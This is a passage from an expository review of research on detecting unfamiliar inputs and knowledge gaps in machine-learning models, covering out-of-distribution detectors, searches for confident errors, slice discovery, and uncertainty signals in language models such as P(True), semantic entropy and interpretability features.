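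In their simplest demonstration, they gave photographs of dogs to a network that had learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. A network can tell cats from vehicles without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

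To find out how much of the error comes from overlapping features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both and the correct answer for each. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. If even the oracle fails on some images, the features probably do not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error". The term is slightly too strong, since a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one cannot.

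They ran the test on four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar photographs from other categories. The Mahalanobis method did worse than the oracle, largely because it also uses features irrelevant to the difference. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the most informative directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they chose those directions by looking at the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

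FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A perfect detector scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 95%. For logit-based methods, the reported average across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy.

Suppose a detector misses 60% of unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold, which wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Given 10,000 familiar inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones, it would raise 500 false alarms and catch 40 of the unfamiliar inputs, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

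Some of these errors come from familiar images that are hard to label. Several labels may fit an ImageNet photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mug on it, so low confidence is appropriate. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with close-ups of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 categories but received confident labels. On these images, all the logit-based methods did about as well as guessing.

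Li and colleagues found similar problems in BART, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, a source not used in its training, the FPR@95 was at least 95%, no better than guessing. This example is weaker than the others because the captions pose the same task with the same labels, so missing the shift matters only if BART also gets the answers wrong.

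*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why classifiers lose the information that detection needs. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a classifier which keeps only what it needs to predict its labels will keep no information about the type of image. The proof assumes that the features marking an image as an X-ray are statistically independent of those marking the disease. Real networks keep some unnecessary information, but the effect still appears in practice. Detectors built on networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the 95% threshold.

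### Tests of the proposed remedies

Combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one could help when the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together, which helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on the other two sets of images. When a fox has the same features as a dog, it also has the same logits, so both scores fail.

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developer collects images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to give every label the same probability on them:

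loss = usual loss on the training data + α × loss on the outliers, with a target probability of 1/N for every label

The number α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues applied this method to a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The method improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known categories, such as noisy or blurred ones. Training had made the network uncertain about unusual images in general, including ones it could otherwise have labeled correctly. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which problem is more common, new classes or poor images.

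A developer can also add an "other" label and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" because they are similar to cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Training on extra categories seems to improve detection more when each category keeps its own label. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 categories and tested how well it detected ten new ones. The average AUROC was 0.76, and it rose to 0.89 when they also trained the network on 80 more categories. To tell those 80 apart, the network had to learn features that a single "other" label would not have required.

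Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on epistemic uncertainty, which Li and colleagues consider the wrong quantity. They argue that unlimited data from the training distribution would settle the model's parameters and eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse.

This argument assumes that enough data will settle every parameter. That was true in the experiment, where Li and colleagues treated only the network's last layer as uncertain. Young's example of the hidden coin flip shows that it is not true of every model. An ideal ensemble would keep members that disagree about regions without data, but real members often learn the same rule.

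Larger networks with more varied training data do better, and Li and colleagues recommend broad pre-training to anyone who uses a classifier for detection. But progress on difficult cases was slow. The largest network they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on an internet-scale set of images. Even with its features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse. Some of the apparent gains from scale arose because certain networks had already seen the supposedly new classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Those networks' detection scores jumped while their accuracy hardly changed.

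### Density models

A density model learns, without labels, how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones. A more accurate density model can still be a worse detector, as Li and colleagues show with a small example.

Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs come from N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones come from N(2,1), the same curve centred on 2. The developer models the familiar inputs as N(μ,1), and μ = 0 fits the data. Under that model, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, so the detector treats them alike. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve.

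The accurate model detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.86. Now suppose the developer moves μ far to the left, say to −1,000. As a description of the data this is absurd. But the model's density now falls steadily as the number rises, so the detector flags the largest numbers first, and its AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. What matters for detection is a ratio:

probability of x among unfamiliar inputs / probability of x among familiar inputs

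A density model supplies only the bottom half.

Moving μ to the left works only if the developer knows that the unfamiliar inputs will be large, so the example is less damaging than it looks. If the inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, the absurd model's AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. The accurate model is therefore a reasonable hedge for a developer who does not know what to expect. Jaziri and colleagues cite more general results showing that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the unfamiliar inputs relate to the familiar ones.

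Another problem with real density models is that an input's probability depends on the level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that distinguishes breeds will then assign almost any dog a much lower probability than any cat, which doesn't help detect images that show neither, such as aeroplanes.

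Li and colleagues found that larger density models of celebrity faces were not consistently better at detecting photographs of other things. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, using its reconstruction error as the score. It failed badly on textures because it could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. Some researchers instead test whether an input is typical, meaning it resembles the bulk of the data in some summary measure. Li and colleagues reply that someone still has to choose the measure, and different choices can give opposite answers for the same input.

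### Results since the critique

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found that some apparent detection failures are caused by faulty tests. In one test on scanned documents, a detector got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and trained new networks, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

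This mistake does not account for the problems the critique describes. Balachandran developed a check for it and ran it on 24 pairs of standard image collections. The check flagged only one pair, which he attributes to the similarity of the two collections. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier given the correct labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. Most of the information needed to separate the inputs was therefore present in these networks, but the detectors did not isolate it. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they selected the informative directions.

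More encouraging evidence comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They took large image and language models pretrained on broad data and, without changing them, fitted two detectors to their features using unlabeled examples of familiar inputs. One detector measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance from the overall average. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how typical a new input is.

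Using features from DINOv3-L, a recent image model, ReSCOPED distinguished CIFAR-100 photographs from those in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different categories, with an AUROC of 0.943. This is close to the results of earlier networks given extra training on labeled examples. The better of the two detectors varied by dataset with weaker models, but the difference almost disappeared with the strongest ones, which suggests that the features matter more than the formula. ReSCOPED also added only about 5 milliseconds per input for a language model with 4 billion parameters.

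These results are compatible with the critique. Li and colleagues object mainly to classifiers trained only on the familiar classes, and a broadly trained model has many features that those classifiers lack. It has also probably seen many ordinary animals and vehicles, so the test shows that it can tell one familiar collection from another. This is useful to a developer whose system should accept only certain inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the model can detect objects that are new to it. Anthony and colleagues left broadly trained models out of their study because the training data probably included the test images or similar ones.

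Even a good detector does not show what is wrong with an input. A noisy image may need to be discarded, while a new class calls for more training data. Jaziri and colleagues prove that a single score cannot always distinguish between such cases, because many different inputs share the same score. In the dog and fox example, replacing half the dogs with foxes could leave the distribution of maximum logits unchanged. Jaziri and colleagues' method adds noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model, and compares the result with the original in several ways at several noise levels. In their tests, it detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as leading methods and could also identify the type of shift.

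### Where detection works

Detection is most reliable when unfamiliar inputs are of a completely different type from the training data and the detector uses features from a broadly trained model. Yang and colleagues tested such features on specialised collections, including medical and satellite images. The detector measured the distance from each new image to the nearest training images. At the 95% threshold, it accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain.

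Further training the broadly trained network on the specialised labels undid much of the benefit. One such network accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of new classes within the domain. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend two stages. A detector using the network's original features first rejects images of the wrong type. A second detector, based on the specialised classifier, then looks for new classes among the rest. The first stage would stop a holiday photograph from reaching an X-ray classifier, but the second, weaker stage would still have to catch a rare lung disease.

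Rare diseases are a serious problem for medical classifiers because many individually rare conditions can together be common. The system in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) trained on 26 groups of skin conditions, including acne, eczema and melanoma. It had to recognise conditions such as cellulitis, impetigo and canker sores as unfamiliar. These resemble the training data much more closely than an aeroplane resembles a dog. In *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), a Google engineer who worked on the skin research says that a model that detects such a case can defer to a human expert instead of guessing.

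Conroy also describes Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw team that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. Websites were using it more than 600 million times a day at the time. New slang and topics constantly change what the comments look like. The team trained Perspective to flag comments it was uncertain about, so that moderators could review them first. According to the team, this allowed moderators to correct more than 80% of the mistakes the system would otherwise have made. Conroy does not say what share of comments moderators had to read, so it is unclear how much work this saved. The remaining mistakes, up to a fifth of the total, were in comments the system had not flagged.

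## Finding gaps and biases in the training data

Moderators looking for the mistakes that Perspective did not flag would have to read comments it had scored with confidence, most of them correctly. But confident errors often share a cause. If the system misjudged one comment because it contained a new slur, it probably misjudged others with the same slur. Researchers have used such patterns to search for groups of cases that a model gets wrong, instead of judging one input at a time.

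### A guided search for confident errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who came up with the white-dog example, treat the model as a black box. Their algorithm needs only the model's labels and confidence scores for a set of new cases, plus an oracle, such as a human expert, that can give the true labels for a limited number of them. The designer picks a critical class, for which false positives are harmful, and the algorithm searches all the cases that the model put in that class with confidence above the 65% threshold. For the cat and dog photographs, the critical class was "cat".

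The algorithm first divides these cases into groups. Each group has a short description, such as "white coat and long nose", taken from a list of feature combinations common in the data. A good group contains cases with similar features and similar confidence scores, and differs from the other groups on both. If two photographs look alike and get similar confidence scores, the model probably labeled them for the same reason, so an error on one suggests an error on the other.

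The algorithm then has to decide which groups to send to the oracle. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. Here each group is a machine. A confident error earns 1, and each query costs up to 0.2. After trying one case from every group, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest value of

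average reward + √(2 ln(total queries) / queries to this group)

Suppose the oracle has labeled ten photographs from group A and two from group B, and found eight errors in A and none in B. With 0.2 subtracted for each query, the average rewards are 0.6 for A and −0.2 for B. The square-root term adds 0.70 for A and 1.58 for B, because B has had fewer queries. The totals are 1.30 and 1.38, so the next query goes to B. If that photograph isn't an error either, the totals become 1.32 and 1.11, and the search returns to A.

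Even a group with many errors eventually runs out of them, so the algorithm gives older results less weight. Each result's weight is the number of cases left in the group now divided by the number left when the oracle gave that result.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Cases | Missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence about a film positive or negative? | 10,000 | Some kinds of negative sentence |
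| Is a sentence subjective or objective? | 10,000 | Some kinds of sentence |
| Is an Amazon review positive or negative? | 50,000 | All book reviews (the model learned from electronics) |
| Does a photograph show a cat or a dog? | 25,000 | Black cats, and dogs of any colour but black |

The oracle could label 20% of the confidently classified cases. The measure of success was regret, the difference between the reward from a search and the reward from always choosing the best group. The method had lower regret than picking cases at random or picking those with the lowest confidence. It also did better than picking the cases least similar to the training data, even though only that approach had access to the training data. Among the photographs, the method queried few white cats, which the model had learned to label correctly, and queried white chihuahuas until none were left.

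In three of the four tasks, the researchers made the gap by removing coherent groups, which favours a method that looks for coherent groups. On the more realistic Amazon task, an existing bandit algorithm was slightly better than theirs at choosing among the groups. A budget of 20% is also generous, since it would mean labelling 200,000 of a million cases. The search can only find errors in the collection it is given.

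### What the search assumes

The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Suppose 1,000 confidently labeled cases include 50 errors, 40 of them in one group of 100 cases. A search that finds this group can catch those 40 errors with little more than 100 queries, while the same number of random checks would catch about 5.

If the features have nothing to do with the errors, every group contains about 5% errors, and finding one error doesn't help the algorithm find the next. A hundred queries will catch about 5 errors, whatever their order. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues cite, no search method beats blind search when averaged over all the ways a problem could be arranged. A method can do better only by exploiting a pattern, and here there is none.

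For example, if the data recorded only each animal's colour, the search could show that the model makes errors on white animals, but it could not pick out the dogs among them.

### Paying people to find errors

People can use knowledge that the recorded features don't include. In Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find web pages that a hate-speech filter would wrongly pass as harmless. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each one the filter got wrong. The bonus rose with the filter's confidence, so workers earned the most for finding unknown unknowns.

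Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. The researchers therefore made each kind of error a separate task. Some workers also submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong, so trusted reviewers had to check the submissions.

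For comparison, other reviewers inspected pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores, which usually turns up more errors than a random sample. The filter had misclassified 9% of these pages, compared with 27% of the pages workers submitted. For a second filter, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the filter was 100% confident that the page was harmless. Because workers were looking for failures, these percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the filters fail in ordinary use.

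Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on some of the errors the workers had found. It classified the rest of those errors well, which supports the assumption that confident errors cluster. It did poorly on the errors from the sampled pages, so the two methods had found different kinds of mistake.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines human and automated search. An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers try to find exceptions. Given the rule "white animals are cats", most people would soon think of a white dog.

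### Accuracy by group

When developers already suspect that a model does worse for some group, they can measure its accuracy on that group separately. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 1,000 test cases, and 50 of the cases come from one group. If its accuracy on that group is 60%, it makes 20 errors there and 30 on the other 950 cases, where its accuracy is 96.8%. The group makes up 5% of the cases but accounts for 40% of the errors. Raising the model's accuracy on the group to 96.8% would raise its overall accuracy by less than 2 points, so a developer who watches only overall accuracy has little reason to investigate the group.

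*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known 2018 finding that commercial facial recognition systems from leading companies were much less accurate at classifying the faces of women with darker skin. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that skin-disease classifiers do worse on darker skin, which was underrepresented in their training data.

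Small groups make accuracy estimates imprecise. With 50 cases and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so another sample could easily give 53% or 67%. The problem gets worse for combinations of traits, because a subgroup that makes up a tenth of this group would have only five test cases.

### Automated discovery of subgroups

Slice discovery algorithms automatically look for groups on which a model does poorly, including groups that people wouldn't measure separately unless they already suspected a problem, such as white dogs. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. Many algorithms take a network's numerical representation of each image and cluster the images in a way that tends to group errors together. A person then looks at each cluster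 and tries to say what its images have in common.

To test whether people draw the right conclusions, Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked where an object detector was failing. An answer counted as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on images that fitted the student's description. Students answered correctly 35% of the time for sets of random errors, 49% for sets from an algorithm called PlaneSpot and 73% for sets from another called Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

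Finding similar images did not guarantee a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. For example, if a detector misses 30% of all trains and 30% of trains in snow, an algorithm that collects similar-looking errors could still return 20 missed trains in snow, and a student would wrongly blame the snow. Checking the detector on more snowy trains, including those it got right, would reveal the mistake.

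CB-SLICE is meant to make the explanations more reliable by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size", and then computes its label from those predictions. CB-SLICE groups the model's errors by the concepts behind them. In one test, a model had to distinguish land birds from water birds, and researchers already knew that it relied partly on the background. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had misclassified because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in that collection are water birds. The background alone could not explain these errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

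CB-SLICE matched or beat four other discovery methods at recovering known weak groups in four image collections. It is less clear how many unknown groups it would find. It also needs a complete list of concepts that can describe the failures, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues' method needs suitable features.

Similar methods exist for language models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each test question requires, arranges the skills in a tree, and tests each branch for low accuracy. On a standard set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. Further training on data aimed at a model's weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics data. The method does not correct for the number of branches it tests, so some apparent weaknesses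 may be due to chance.

The method in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) is closer to Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach. It searches a collection of facts too large to test in full, choosing each batch of questions to provoke new errors, and stops when the budget runs out.

An oracle can also help define the groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked for human judgments on whether online comments belonged to the same group. A few hundred judgments were enough to identify comments about women or comments about Christians, groups in which the comments share many words. Groups based on readers' reactions, such as disagreement, were generally harder to identify, although the best combination of methods identified the disagreement group with 86% accuracy using 250 of a possible 12,504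 judgments.

### Missing data and biased labels

When data are missing, comparing a model's predictions with the true labels reveals its errors, as with the white dog. Sometimes the data lack only a particular combination of features. CB-SLICE found that a model misclassified some blond men, even though it identified each of their features correctly, because few training photographs combined those features.

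Biased labels, such as the prejudiced employer's hiring decisions, are harder to detect. Suppose 100 qualified people from each of two groups apply to that employer, who accepts 80 from one group and 50 from the other, and a model learns to reproduce these decisions exactly. The model's accuracy is 100% for both groups when measured against the employer's decisions, but 80% and 50% when measured against who was qualified. Reporting accuracy by group would not reveal the gap between the groups if the employer supplied the labels, and a guided search would find no errors if the employer served as the oracle.

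The difference in acceptance rates is a reason to investigate, but the employer's records alone cannot show whether it comes from prejudice or from a difference in qualifications. Finding out requires a measure that prejudice could not have affected, such as a work test whose markers do not know who took it. Job performance is only a partial substitute, because nobody observes it for the people the employer rejected.

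Consistent errors are especially easy for a model to learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small language models learned from mixtures of right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers followed a consistent pattern, the models favoured whichever kind was more common. They gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one 47% of the time when there were equal numbers of each, and 10% of the time when there were four wrong answers for every right one.

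Random errors did less damage. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured the right answer 80% of the time. The paper cautions that this is not evidence of a preference for truth. Random errors are scattered across many answers, so each wrong answer can be rarer than the right one. An employer's prejudice is more like the consistent errors.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

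According to Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short video for users, a model knows a lot about topics that appear often in its training data and less about rare, recent or niche ones. Outsiders usually cannot check this because companies rarely publish their training data. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public. They searched its 97 million documents for the answers to about 14,000 questions, and used another language model to discard passages that contained the right words by coincidence.

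The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. When the search found no document with the answer, a model with 1.9 billion parameters was right only about 1% of the time. The smallest models didn't show this pattern, but they got almost nothing right at any frequency. Giving the larger models a passage that contained the answer made frequency matter less.

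*LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model during training and found that it was better at recalling facts that appeared often in its training text, but that frequency alone did not determine what it learned or forgot. Recall also depends on the name used in the question. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts under different names. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Models were more accurate when the person or thing appeared more often in the training text, and also when the particular name did.

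Uneven coverage can also skew an answer without making it wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. The more one account outnumbered the other in a public collection of web pages, the more often models left out the rarer one. That collection is only a proxy for the models' training data, and some of the rarer accounts may be mistakes.

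Leading models often store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to supply the missing detail. They then asked about the fact without the article, using different wordings and reversing the question.

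Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could answer questions about 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised these figures by 20 and 11 percentage points. The article's text may have helped the model guess some details, which would make the storage figures too high. Even so, a wrong answer about an obscure fact is weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

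## Signals inside language models of what they do not know

Users need a warning when a language model's answer may be wrong, whether the model never learned the fact or stored it but cannot retrieve it. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the confidence a model states in words, in how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times, and in the numbers the network computes as it processes the question.

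### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is among the best-known early studies. It tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

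Open questions have no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". In tests on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming and story completion, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. The models also judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's mistakes are answers to which it already gives a fairly high probability.

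P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate made before there is any answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question alone. The largest model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't with these AUROCs:

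| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, programming and stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration carried over to new subjects less well than ranking did. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. But P(IK) changed appropriately with new information. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

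To test whether such a score reflects only how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that were the same size but trained on different text. On 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. The scores therefore contain some information about the particular model, but gaps of 5 to 7 points are small for questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

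### Semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

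Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second language model or a similar tool.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The simplest version uses the same entropy formula as for ensembles, but with natural logarithms and each group's share of the answers as its probability.

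Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers have different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. (The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

Grouping by meaning prevents differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would have an entropy of 1.10 if counted as three answers, but they form one group with an entropy of zero. The grouping can still go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998.

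Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.70 for P(True). For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the model's new answers to those questions varied.

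### When every sample is wrong

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for a true answer repeated ten times. *Semantic Energy* (2025) compares two questions, one on a subject that appeared often in the model's training data and one on a rare subject. If the model gives five identical answers to each, both questions have an entropy of zero, even if all five answers to the question on the rare subject are wrong.

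Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude consistent errors from their definition of confabulation. The frequency of these errors depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's hallucinations on one question set. Popular misconceptions are especially likely to cause repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58.

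Newer models give similar results. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, the sampled answers all fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

Some of those zeros probably came from coarse grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of checking whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed in a single figure could end up in the same group. A version of the method that used degrees of similarity instead of groups raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The grouping had therefore hidden informative variation in the answers.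 The same change raised the AUROC only from 0.48 to 0.55 on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

The probabilities a model gives to its words can reveal some of the remaining errors. On six of the seven sets, among questions with a single group of answers, these probabilities typically showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the set, looked more certain than the median correct answer.

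### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Researchers can also look inside the network for a sign that it lacks an answer. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, which represents the numbers in a layer as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. To interpret a feature, researchers examine the text that activates it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated the first feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

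The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the feature's influence made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect on average, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in the two larger models they tested.

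Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text. The model therefore distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names before anyone trained it to decline questions, and the later training seems to have reused that distinction. Even so, the model did not report its ignorance accurately, and still leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked it directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

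*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how similar features interact in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. This lets the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologises. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

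This mechanism relies on familiarity, so it fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no correct title to give. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a likely continuation. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about the less famous Josh Batson.

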